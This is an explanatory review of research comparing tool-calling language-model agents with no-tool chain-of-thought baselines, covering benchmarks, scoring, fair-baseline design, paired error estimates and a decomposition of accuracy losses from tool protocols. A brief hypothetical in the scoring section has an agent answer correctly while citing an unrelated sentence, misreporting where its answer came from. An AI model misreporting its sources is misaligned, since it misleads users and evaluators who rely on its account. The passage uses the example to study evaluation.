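# Tool-Calling Agents Compared with No-Tool Chain-of-Thought: Answer Accuracy and Evidence Grounding

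## Tool-calling agents, no-tool baselines and evidence scores

A tool-calling agent is a language model that can request a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, read its output and continue until it answers. Developers add tools because they expect better answers. A calculator should prevent arithmetic errors, and a search engine should supply facts that the model never learned or learned badly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Tools All We Need?* that researchers widely assume this benefit, mostly based on tests with clean inputs.

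To test whether a tool raises accuracy, researchers run the same model on the same questions without tools, usually letting it write out its reasoning before it answers. This run is the no-tool baseline. A separate question is whether an agent's correct answers rest on the evidence it had. Accuracy alone does not show this, because a model can reach a correct answer from memory or by luck and then cite an unrelated passage.

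A school arithmetic problem is enough to show both. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May; how many clips did she sell in the two months together? *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces the problem with its reference solution: 48/2 = 24 clips in May, then 48 + 24 = 72 in all. Zhang and colleagues turned it into a test of evidence as well by surrounding the one useful sentence with four useless ones and numbering all five. One of their versions runs as follows, in slightly altered wording:

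- Sentence 0: Sales go up and down from month to month.
- Sentence 1: Keeping track of sales helps a seller to see trends.
- Sentence 2: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May.
- Sentence 3: Sales data can reveal patterns.
- Sentence 4: A good strategy can raise later sales.

Sentence 2 is the gold evidence, the text that a test's makers marked as supporting the correct answer. The other four are distractors, which resemble evidence but do not help. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under instructions to stay on topic without helping with the sum.

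### The tool-calling loop

The model never runs the calculator. It writes a request in a fixed format and ordinary software does the rest, an arrangement that Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls a contract between the application and the model. The developer's part is to describe each tool: what it is called, what it is for, and what inputs it takes. The description of the inputs is a schema, a template in the data format JSON. A run on the Natalia problem then goes like this:

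1. The developer's program sends the model the question, the five sentences and the description of a function called "calculate".
2. The model returns a call instead of an answer. The call names the function and supplies an argument, here the expression 48 + 48/2.
3. The program evaluates the expression and gets 72.
4. The program sends the model everything so far, now with the model's own call and the output 72 added.
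5. The model either makes another call or answers. Here it answers 72 and names sentence 2 as its evidence.

OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same cycle. A model can request several calls at once or repeat the cycle many times, for instance by asking first for 48/2 and then for 48 + 24. Anthropic runs the cycle on its own servers for some tools, such as web search, and the developer normally receives the finished answer with a record of the calls.

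The software guarantees only the third step. If the model had sent 48 + 48 × 2, the calculator would have correctly returned 144, but the expression would still have been wrong. The model has to choose the expression with or without a calculator. A tool-calling agent must also write a valid call and carry the output over into the answer, and it can fail at either.

JSON is still the standard format for tool calls, but no longer the only one. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tests 14 models to compare JSON calls with programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a Python script that calls the tools. With JSON, the model needs an extra turn for each call in a dependent chain. The newer models do at least as well with scripts as with JSON, while three older GPT models do worse with scripts.

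Early calculator tools for language models had no agent loop. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models on solutions that put calculations such as 48/2=24 inside double angle brackets. At test time, a program detected the brackets, evaluated the expression in Python and inserted the result in place of what the model would have written after the equals sign. Present agents work more like *ReAct* by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in which the model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation. The model could only fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence on that page containing a given string, or finish with an answer.

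### Chain-of-thought without tools

Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with a few worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, using eight for most of their arithmetic tests. Large models then worked through new problems the same way. For the problem about Natalia, a model would write something like, "She sold 48 clips in April. Half of 48 is 24, so she sold 24 in May. 48 plus 24 is 72."

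Once the model has written 24, that number is part of the text it continues from, so it can start the second sum from there. Wei and colleagues tested whether the order matters by having models give the answer before the reasoning, and the models did about as well as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots brought no real gain either, so extra length alone does not explain the benefit.

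An instruction can replace worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt. In their no-tool prompt, Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to think step by step before writing anything else, then list the numbers of the sentences it used and give the final answer. Because the model lists its evidence, researchers can compare its evidence score with the agent's.

### What a tool can add

A calculator does computation that the model could in principle do itself, since everything needed is already in the input, whereas a search engine provides information that the model can't work out by reasoning, such as today's temperature in Paris. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of tool in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, giving one sub-agent web search and another a Python sandbox.

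GSM8K tests computation. Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and set 1,000 aside for testing. The Natalia problem comes from the training portion. Each problem contains the facts needed to solve it, apart from everyday knowledge such as the number of days in a week, so a search tool would add little information.

For questions about the wider world, what a test measures depends largely on what the prompt contains. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses the term "closed-book question answering" for the condition in which the model receives only the question, so a correct answer must come from memory or reasoning. If the experimenter also puts the necessary passages in the prompt, the task becomes reading comprehension.

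A search tool can add information when the model starts with only the question, but if the model already has the passages, search can at most help it pick out the right sentence. In the first case, search may be useful even for facts that appeared in training. The small models in *NanoKnow* (2026) answered more questions correctly when given a relevant passage from their own training data.

HotpotQA can be used for either kind of test. It has 112,779 questions, most of which require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. One example in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) asks for the earlier band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. The article on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a second article shows that he sang in Malfunkshun. Crowd workers marked the sentences that lead to each answer, five in this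 case, so evidence can be scored. However, in a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% needed only one of the two articles.

In the distractor setting of HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues give the system ten paragraphs, two of them gold and eight retrieved by a search on the question. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to find the paragraphs itself. Later experiments differ in the same way. Yao and colleagues gave their model only the question, so the agent could fetch text that the closed-book chain-of-thought baseline did not have. Zhang and colleagues gave the baseline and the agent the same passages, distractors included, and their search tool looks through sentences already in the prompt. A gain from search would therefore reflect new information in the first study and better selection from the supplied text in the second, so the two results do not bear on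 the same claim.

*An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) compares a model that sees only the question, a model that also receives one retrieved paragraph, and a full search agent. The software retrieves the paragraph by using the question itself as the query. This middle condition helps to separate the value of having some text from the value of letting the model choose its own searches.

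BrowseComp is the hardest of the three for a model without tools. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, which are difficult for both people and models but have short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's creators confirmed that the version of ChatGPT available at the time failed on the questions with and without browsing.

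The original set contains questions and answers but no supporting pages to score evidence against. For 830 of the questions, Chen and colleagues had annotators verify supporting documents, an average of 6.1 per question, and placed these in a fixed collection of 100,195 documents that every agent searches. Annotators separately marked the documents that contain the final answer, and Chen and colleagues call only those "gold", which is narrower than the usual meaning. *CORE* (2026) adds two newer related sets with document-level evidence labels. One has 232 questions on Wikipedia, and the other uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with a collection of 553 million web documents.

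### Scoring the answer and the evidence

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly, which depends on the rule for judging answers. Exact match requires an answer to match the reference answer word for word. Before comparing the two, software usually puts both into lower case and strips articles, punctuation and surplus spaces, as Roberts and colleagues describe. This strict rule rejected "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" because the reference was "Kate Mulgrew". Roberts and colleagues read 150 rejected answers by hand and found that 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing.

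Contains-match normally accepts an answer if the reference appears anywhere in it. If the reference is "72", it accepts "She sold 72 clips", which exact match would reject, but it would also accept "either 72 or 96". On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues apply exact match to the smallest of their three models and contains-match to the other two, so the three accuracies are not strictly comparable. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues use another language model to compare the answer with the reference.

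None of these rules depends on the evidence. Suppose an agent sends 48 + 48/2 to the calculator, receives 72, answers 72, and names sentence 3, which is about patterns in sales data, as its evidence. It gets full credit for accuracy, but its evidence-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall between the evidence a system names and the gold evidence, is zero. An agent that names sentence 2 but answers 24, the sales for May alone, gets zero for accuracy and an evidence-F1 of 1.

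The number 48 occurs only in sentence 2, so the first agent probably read that sentence and then misreported where the number came from. Researchers call an answer grounded if the evidence available to the agent supports it and the agent derived it from that evidence, so this 72 may well qualify despite the wrong citation. A model could also score perfectly on both the answer and the citation without deriving anything. The Natalia problem is in a public training set, so the model could remember 72 and then name sentence 2 because no other sentence contains a number.

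Models sometimes reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K solutions by the model LaMDA and found two that had reached the right number by coincidence. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct HotpotQA answers each from an agent and a chain-of-thought baseline, and found invented facts or reasoning behind 6% of the agent's answers and 14% of the baseline's. These samples are small and the models date from 2022, so the rates may not hold for current agents. In both studies, people had to read each solution to find the problem, since all of these answers had been scored as correct.

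## Building a fair no-tool baseline

Comparing an agent with a no-tool baseline isolates the effect of the tool only if everything else stays the same. Both need the same model, questions, visible text, answer format and scoring rule, as well as a similar token budget (the number of words or parts of words the model may read and write). A mismatch in any of these can favour either side.

### What goes wrong when conditions differ

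If the agent and the baseline use different models, the result mixes the effect of the tool with the difference between the models. This can happen by accident when someone quotes the best tool score and the best no-tool score from a table that covers several models. The text the baseline can read matters as much. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues gave their baseline the passages, while Yao and colleagues did not.

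A comparison can be unfair even when both sides answer the same questions, if one side's results determined which questions went into the test. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-4B without tools on several public datasets and kept the 500 questions from each that were hardest for the model. They reasoned that a question a small model can already answer reveals little about tools. But the filter removes the baseline's successes and keeps questions that an agent might also have failed. Some of the baseline's failures were probably also bad luck, so even a second no-tool run would look like an improvement. The bias is largest for Qwen3-4B and smaller for models that struggle with different questions.

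The same benchmark suggests how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. In the filtering run, which measured word overlap between each answer and the reference, Qwen3-4B scored zero on the HotpotQA and SQuAD v2 questions that Li and colleagues kept. In the main experiment, again without tools, another language model judged 22.6% of its HotpotQA answers and 70.2% of its SQuAD v2 answers to be correct. Both the run and the scoring rule changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

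Exact-match scoring penalises a baseline that answers in a full sentence if the agent has a separate field for the bare number. Answer format can also affect the reasoning itself, so Zhang and colleagues test the function-calling format separately from the tool.

### The ReAct comparison on HotpotQA

Yao and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM-540B with six worked examples and scored its HotpotQA answers by exact match.

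| Method | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 |
| Chain-of-thought, vote over 21 samples | 33.4 |
| Tool calls without written thoughts | 25.7 |
| ReAct (thoughts and tool calls) | 27.4 |
| Vote first, ReAct if no answer wins half the votes | 34.2 |
| ReAct first, vote if it returns no answer | 35.1 |

On HotpotQA, chain-of-thought beat ReAct by two points, 29.4 to 27.4. On FEVER, a test of checking factual claims, ReAct won 60.9 to 56.3. The HotpotQA figures are easy to misquote because an appendix also gives ReAct with PaLM-540B a score of 29.4, on a random subset of 500 questions. That it matches the chain-of-thought score is a coincidence. The choice of questions apparently changed ReAct's score by as much as the gap between the two methods.

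Exact match also understated the accuracy of both methods. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method and judged that 29% of ReAct's and 28% of the baseline's were right but did not match the reference wording. If those rates held for all the wrong answers, both methods would have been right on nearly half the questions. The comparison is still valid because exact match affected both methods about equally.

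The baseline's worked examples may also have put it at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues made them by deleting the actions and observations from the examples they had written for the agent. This kept the questions the same, but reasoning written around a series of searches may not be the best way to answer from memory.

### Five strategies, four models and 342 experiments

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, found this problem and four others in the literature, and recommended a remedy for each:

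1. Researchers change the tool and the strategy for using it at the same time. Every strategy should get the same tool.
2. They force the baseline into the agent's format, for instance by using the agent's prompt with the tool switched off. A comparison should include several no-tool baselines, some of them free-form.
3. They test only one model, although the best strategy varies between models. They should test several.
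4. They use one prompt with one set of worked examples. They should repeat the test with different sets.
5. They ignore cost. They should count the tokens that each method reads and writes.

Jacovi and colleagues then ran 342 experiments that followed this advice, most with 250 or 500 questions. They tested GPT-3, Flan-UL2-20B and two sizes of Flan-PaLM, with three, five or seven worked examples in the prompt. The models could use Google Search on StrategyQA and MuSiQue, which test factual knowledge, and a calculator on GSM8K and DROP, which test arithmetic.

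Three of the five strategies used the tool while the model was writing its answer. SelfAsk split the question into smaller ones and searched for each, Inline let the model write a tool call in the middle of a sentence, and Interleaving used each reasoning step as a search query. The other two, RARR and Check & Fix, used the tool to correct text the model had already written. The no-tool baselines were ordinary chain-of-thought and versions of SelfAsk and Inline in which the model wrote the tool's output itself.

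A no-tool baseline had the best average score in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. One of the ten is doubtful because Flan-UL2 could not handle the DROP prompts and has no reported scores on that dataset. Where tools scored higher, the margin was sometimes tiny. On GSM8K, Flan-PaLM-62B with a calculator beat its best baseline by one correct answer out of 1,500, and GPT-3 did so by two out of 750.

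Flan-UL2 had a larger average gain from the calculator on GSM8K, about six points, but the gain came entirely from the prompt with three worked examples. With that prompt, chain-of-thought scored 7.2% and the calculator version scored 26.6%. With five or seven examples, chain-of-thought scored slightly higher. Testing only the three-example prompt would have shown a gain of 19 points.

Search helped more clearly on MuSiQue, where questions require several facts. GPT-3 averaged an F1 score of 34.3 with its best search strategy and 29.2 with its best baseline. F1 here scores only the words of the answer, so it doesn't measure whether evidence supports the answer.

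Jacovi and colleagues report that tool use typically took 5 to 10 times as many prompt tokens and 2 to 5 times as many generated tokens, although they write "orders of magnitude" in the abstract. The increase varied widely. In the search tests, prompts averaged 353 tokens for the baseline and 4,729 for RARR, whereas GPT-3 with the Inline calculator generated 62 tokens per answer, hardly more than the baseline's 58.

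Models called the tool in 70–80% of cases with SelfAsk and in more than 90% with the other strategies, so a lack of tool use does not explain the weak results. Jacovi and colleagues read 50 wrong answers and found that most followed from a bad tool call. In the search tests, about 60% of the errors began with a wrong query, 10% with a poor search result and 30% with a wrong inference from a good result. With the calculator, 80% began with a wrong input and 20% with a wrong inference. The sample is small, but it fits the accuracy results, since a calculator can't correct a wrong input.

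Tools also did not generally help more on questions involving obscure subjects or large numbers, where Jacovi and colleagues expected the greatest benefit. When a call failed in their set-up, the model wrote the tool's output itself, so some of the answers counted under tool use did not depend on a tool. This may have narrowed the gap between the conditions.

### Questions built so that memory fails

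Questions from public datasets may appear in a model's training data, which would help the no-tool baseline. For *ToolQA*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by writing questions about data the models were unlikely to have seen. One question asks whether a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago on a certain date was cancelled or diverted, which an agent can look up in a table of about four million flights. Other questions draw on an invented personal diary or on records of who has written papers with whom. Easy questions usually need one piece of information, while hard ones need several or a further step such as taking an average.

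| Method | Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no tools | GPT-3.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Chain-of-thought, no tools | GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| ReAct with tools | GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| ReAct with tools | GPT-3 | 43.1 | 5.1 |

The best tool scores, 43.1% on easy questions and 8.2% on hard ones, come from different models. There is no score for GPT-3 without tools, so the like-for-like comparison is within GPT-3.5, where ReAct scored about 32 percentage points higher than chain-of-thought on easy questions and 7 points higher on hard ones. The prompts also differed, since the agents saw eight demonstrations of tool use and the chain-of-thought baseline got only an instruction to think step by step.

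Even the 5% accuracy without tools overstates what the model knew about the special data. One of the eight easy topics consists of 100 GSM8K problems chosen because ChatGPT had got them wrong. When Zhuang and colleagues ran the test, ChatGPT answered 26% of them correctly, and 30% with chain-of-thought. This is the same selection effect as before, since some of the original failures were bad luck. On the other seven topics, ChatGPT averaged 1.6% with chain-of-thought.

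ToolQA therefore measures whether a model can operate the tools when it has no other way to find the answer, while Jacovi and colleagues tested whether tools improve on what a model can already do. The large gain on ToolQA is therefore compatible with the small gains that Jacovi and colleagues found. Wrong inputs to tools were a weakness of the agents in both studies, and were the most common error that Zhuang and colleagues found on ToolQA, at 45% of errors on easy questions and 48% on hard ones.

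### Models trained to call tools

Jacovi and colleagues taught their models to use tools through a few examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to use tools, which can reverse the result of a comparison. Yao and colleagues found early evidence of this with two smaller versions of PaLM. ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA when they only prompted the models, but the best after they trained the models on 3,000 successful runs of each method.

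Training has also changed agents' typical mistake. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents tend to call tools even when they could answer directly. A signal in the models' internal activity indicated quite reliably whether a task needed a tool. Using this signal to steer the models cut tool calls by 38%, with only a 1.7% loss in accuracy.

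The no-tool baseline remains hard to beat on school arithmetic. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on 500 GSM8K questions with and without tools. With tools, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.0%, a difference of four questions, and GPT-5.4's rose from 94.2% to 94.8%, a difference of three. Search improved several of their models much more on factual questions.

Once a model has been trained to use tools, it is no longer obvious what the same model without tools would be. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that answer questions about images and can write code to edit an image or do a calculation. The baselines were the agent itself, told not to write code, and a separate model the researchers trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, but without tool calls.

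Both baselines have weaknesses. An agent trained with tools may do badly without them because the situation is unfamiliar, which would exaggerate the tools' value. The separate model avoids this problem, but its training differs from the agent's. A conclusion is safer when both baselines support it. On the maths test WeMath, both baselines beat DeepEyesV2 with tools, which scored 37.8%. The agent scored 43.1% with tools forbidden, and the separate model scored 46.3%. The baselines disagreed on TreeBench, which tests understanding of real-world images. The agent scored 41.5% with tools and 33.1% without them, but the separate model scored 42.2%. These scores suggest that DeepEyesV2 had come to depend on its tools for questions that a similar model can learn to answer without any.

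At least one no-tool baseline also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme did. These figures somewhat favour the no-tool side because it had two chances at each problem. They also leave out the problems that only a baseline solved, which a full comparison has to count.

### Counting the questions on which the two sides disagree

When the agent and the baseline answer the same questions, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the questions that just one of them gets right. If b is the number that only the agent gets right, c is the number that only the baseline gets right, and n is the total number of questions, the effect of the tool is (b − c)/n.

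To see how precise this is, give each question a score of 1 if only the agent is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (b − c)/n. The squared score is 1 for b + c questions and 0 for the rest, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average:

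standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that n = 500, b = 20 and c = 90. The effect is (20 − 90)/500 = −0.14, so the agent is 14 points worse. The standard error is √(20 + 90 − 70²/500)/500 ≈ 0.02, or two points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −18 to −10 points. The effect is seven standard errors from zero, above both the conventional threshold of 1.96 and the value of 5 that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls "beyond doubt".

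Many reports give only the two accuracies, which are not enough to calculate the paired standard error. If the agent scored 54% and the baseline 68% on the same 500 questions, with both right on 250 and both wrong on 140, the paired standard error is about two points. Treating the results as coming from separate sets of questions raises it to about three. The paired method is more precise because both sides tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that researchers publish the paired differences and their standard errors.

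Guo and colleagues report how often tool use turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, as percentages of the questions on which an agent called a tool. DeepEyesV2's tool calls corrected 9.3% of the answers it gave without tools and spoiled 9.4%. With about 28,000 such questions, the net effect is −0.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.3, so there is no sign of an overall benefit or harm. Nearly one answer in five changed between right and wrong, which can't be seen from the two accuracies alone.

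Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the tool, because a model's answers can vary between runs of the same baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. A similar test here would show how many changes to expect without any tool.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Zhang and colleagues ran each arithmetic problem in five versions, and a model that fails one version is likely to fail the others. Counting these as five separate questions would make the standard error too small. Treating all versions of a problem as one unit when estimating the standard error corrects this. Underestimates appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60%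 too small.

### Giving the baseline the same compute

An agent usually reads and writes more text than a baseline that answers once. Suppose the prompt has 350 tokens and each tool call adds 100. If the agent calls the model four times, the model reads 350 + 450 + 550 + 650 = 2,000 tokens, while the baseline reads 350. Extra computation can raise accuracy without any tool, so the agent may beat the baseline because of the computation alone.

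The usual way to use more compute without tools is self-consistency, in which the model answers a question several times with some randomness and the most common answer is chosen. On HotpotQA, a single chain-of-thought answer beat ReAct by 2 points, and a vote over 21 answers widened that lead to 6. When ReAct was combined with self-consistency, three to five samples did as well as 21 samples without ReAct.

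The fixed count of 21 samples was not matched to the agent's token use. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) divides the tokens its agent, DOLORES, uses per task by those the strongest baseline uses, rounds up, and runs the baseline that many times before taking a vote. On SynthWorlds, three runs closed most of the gap, raising the baseline from 0.313 to 0.337, against 0.346 for DOLORES. DOLORES stayed ahead on all four benchmarks, and voting lowered the baseline's score on at least one. The SynthWorlds baseline was itself an agent, but the same method works for a model without tools.

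A baseline can also get one long attempt instead of several short ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave single models ten times the usual output limit and told them to check their work, but every model stopped well before the limit, so a higher limit does not ensure equal token use. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) avoids this problem by adjusting the baseline on separate practice cases until its token use is within 10% of the agent's. It then reports how many tokens each uses on the test.

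Matching compute can shrink an apparent gain without removing it. In an experiment that *PACE* (2026) describes on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro, a system combining several agents scored 71.4%, which was 7.1 points higher than a single chain-of-thought answer (64.3%). Its lead over self-consistency at comparable compute was 2.7 points. In other cases, voting remains far behind. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) compared a vote over 20 chain-of-thought answers with an agent that calls routines learned from earlier tasks. The agent was 9.0 points ahead on murder mysteries and 23.6 points ahead on a task about objects. The number of samples was fixed here too, so the comparison does not show how the two would differ at equal compute.

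Much of this recent work compares one kind of agent with another, and the labels can mislead. "CoT-SC" normally means self-consistency without tools, but *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) uses it to mean running a tool agent three times and having the model combine the results. On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised accuracy from 38.3% to 42.8% and token use from about 9,200 to 35,400 per question. This comparison does not show how accurate the model would be with the same number of tokens and no tools.

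Voting may also help agents less than baselines, even when both use the same number of samples. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) explains that an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, can misdirect every later step. If several runs make the same mistake, a vote can't correct it.

An equal token budget can favour the agent with tools. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that a short program can process a million items with a few dozen tokens of code, while a model that writes out each step needs more tokens for every item. Under a tight limit, the baseline may run out of tokens before it finishes. Li and colleagues found that tools reduced average token use on two harder maths datasets, MATH and Omni-MATH, so a budget based on the agent's average use there would give the baseline fewer tokens than it normally uses. Measuring the accuracy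 of both the agent and the baseline at several budgets keeps the result from depending on a single limit.

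## Splitting the tool effect into prompt format, calling protocol and tool output

Even a fair comparison combines several effects into one difference in accuracy. When a model becomes an agent, it gets a different prompt, has to write tool calls and read the responses, and receives the tool's results. The results could raise accuracy while the new prompt and the calling protocol lower it, and the overall difference would show only the net effect. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by adding the parts of an agent one at a time and measuring accuracy after each addition.

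### From the baseline to the full agent

They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 500 GSM8K questions and 357 HotpotQA questions. Each question appeared in five versions: the original, and four to which GPT-4o-mini had added sentences of one type. For the problem about Natalia's clips, the four types look like this:

- Thematic background adds general remarks, such as the ones about sales data in the five-sentence example.
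- Semantic paraphrase repeats the evidence in other words. Natalia's sales in April came to 48 clips.
- Parallel entity adds somebody in a similar situation. Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.
- Hedged uncertainty adds rumours. Some people say that sales in May might have been about half.

The published example has four added sentences, but the real test apparently used 22 per question. They are fairly gentle distractors on GSM8K because the instructions to GPT-4o-mini banned numbers from every type except the paraphrases, which could reuse only numbers from the original problem. The added text therefore contains no wrong numbers for the model to calculate with.

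On GSM8K the agent had a calculator. On HotpotQA it could search the sentences, read them, compare values and calculate. Four conditions lead from the baseline to the agent:

1. The no-tool baseline reasons step by step and then answers.
2. In the function-call format, the model gets a prompt in the style of a tool-calling agent but has no tool.
3. With the no-op tool, the model can make calls, but the program returns a placeholder with nothing useful in it.
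4. The full agent receives real outputs.

The format cost is the change in accuracy from the baseline to the function-call format. The protocol cost is the further change when the model has to work with the no-op tool, and the tool gain is the change when a working tool replaces it. The two middle accuracies cancel when one adds the three changes, which gives an exact identity:

full agent − no-tool baseline = format cost + protocol cost + tool gain

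Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K went from 85.44% to 84.84%, then to 30.64%, and back up to 52.08%. The identity becomes −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36, so the agent finished 33 points below the same model without a calculator. The results for all three models, averaged over the five versions of each question, are:

| Test and model | No-tool baseline (%) | Format cost | Protocol cost | Tool gain | Full agent (%) | Gap |
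|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.44 | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | 52.08 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.40 | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | 75.76 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72 | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | 76.60 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79 | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | 72.32 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15 | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | 83.03 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06 | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | 86.44 | −0.62 |

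The agent scored lower in all six cases, by 14 to 33 points on GSM8K and by 0.6 to 2.5 points on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools provide useful computation, but that the calling protocol lowers accuracy by more than the tools raise it. They call this a "tool-use tax". Long exchanges did not cause the drop. Limiting the agent to a single round of calls lowered GSM8K accuracy by another 4.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.7 for GPT-4.1-mini, and hardly changed it for Qwen3-32B.

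### The gap without distractors

This loss also occurs without semantic noise, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as happening under noise. In their appendix, which gives results for each version of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% on the original GSM8K questions without tools and 75.4% with a calculator.

| Test and model | Gap on clean questions | Average gap with distractors |
|---|---|---|
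| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −39.8 | −31.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −16.4 | −15.5 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −17.8 | −13.2 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Distractors clearly do not cause the GSM8K gap and, if anything, narrow it. Without tools, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on clean questions to an average of 84.1% on the other four versions, while the agent's rose from 51.2% to 52.3%.

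On clean HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with tools (84.59%) than without (83.75%), a difference of three questions out of 357. Distractors may have made tools a net disadvantage for the two Qwen models on HotpotQA, but all the differences are small.

### What the protocol cost includes

Since the loss appears on clean questions, its cause must lie in how the agent works. The published GSM8K prompts suggest a possible cause. The baseline prompt requires the working first, then the evidence and the answer. Under the agent prompt, the model must use the calculator for all arithmetic and not compute in its head, and its final reply must give the evidence, then the answer, then a short explanation.

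The agent therefore has no set place to reason before it answers. In tests by Wei and colleagues, reasoning written after the answer brought almost no benefit, so the order of these fields could by itself lower accuracy considerably.

The agents may also have had no room to reason before the first call. Zhang and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment in which the model has to begin with a tool call. The main experiment probably worked the same way, since every agent averaged at least one call per GSM8K question. In the problem about Natalia's clips, the baseline can first work out that half of 48 is 24, while an agent that has to start with a call must produce 48 + 48/2 at once. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, yet Qwen3-32B averaged only 1.05 calls, so it had to fit nearly every solution into a single expression or leave steps out.

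An independent experiment shows that forcing a model to call a function can sharply reduce its accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The model got 60% right with ordinary chain-of-thought but only 10% when it had to submit its answers through a function call, because it filled in the function's fields without writing any reasoning first. When the call was optional, accuracy was 57%, but the model used the function for only eight of the 100 problems. GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning and made the call in the same reply, and it lost no accuracy.

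The 50-point loss in Fan's experiment shows that a forced call can sharply lower a model's accuracy even without distractors. It doesn't estimate what happened in the calculator experiment, because Fan's function only submitted an answer and did no arithmetic, and the problems were much harder than GSM8K. In a related test, models that reasoned freely and then put the solution into JSON recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy they had lost by doing both at once.

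Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs* reports that tools such as code interpreters raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points even as the quality of the models' reasoning declined. A tool can apparently make up for lost reasoning if it does enough of the task itself, but a calculator does too little of the task in school arithmetic for that.

The no-op condition has a second problem. To measure how much making a call lowers accuracy, a researcher needs a useless tool that the model can do without. Here the prompt forbids the model from calculating in its head, and the calculator returns nothing, so the model can answer 72 only by disobeying the prompt. Qwen3-4B lost some of its 54 points at this stage because it had no permitted way to do the sum. Restoring the working calculator lets the model calculate again, and that recovery is counted as a tool gain.

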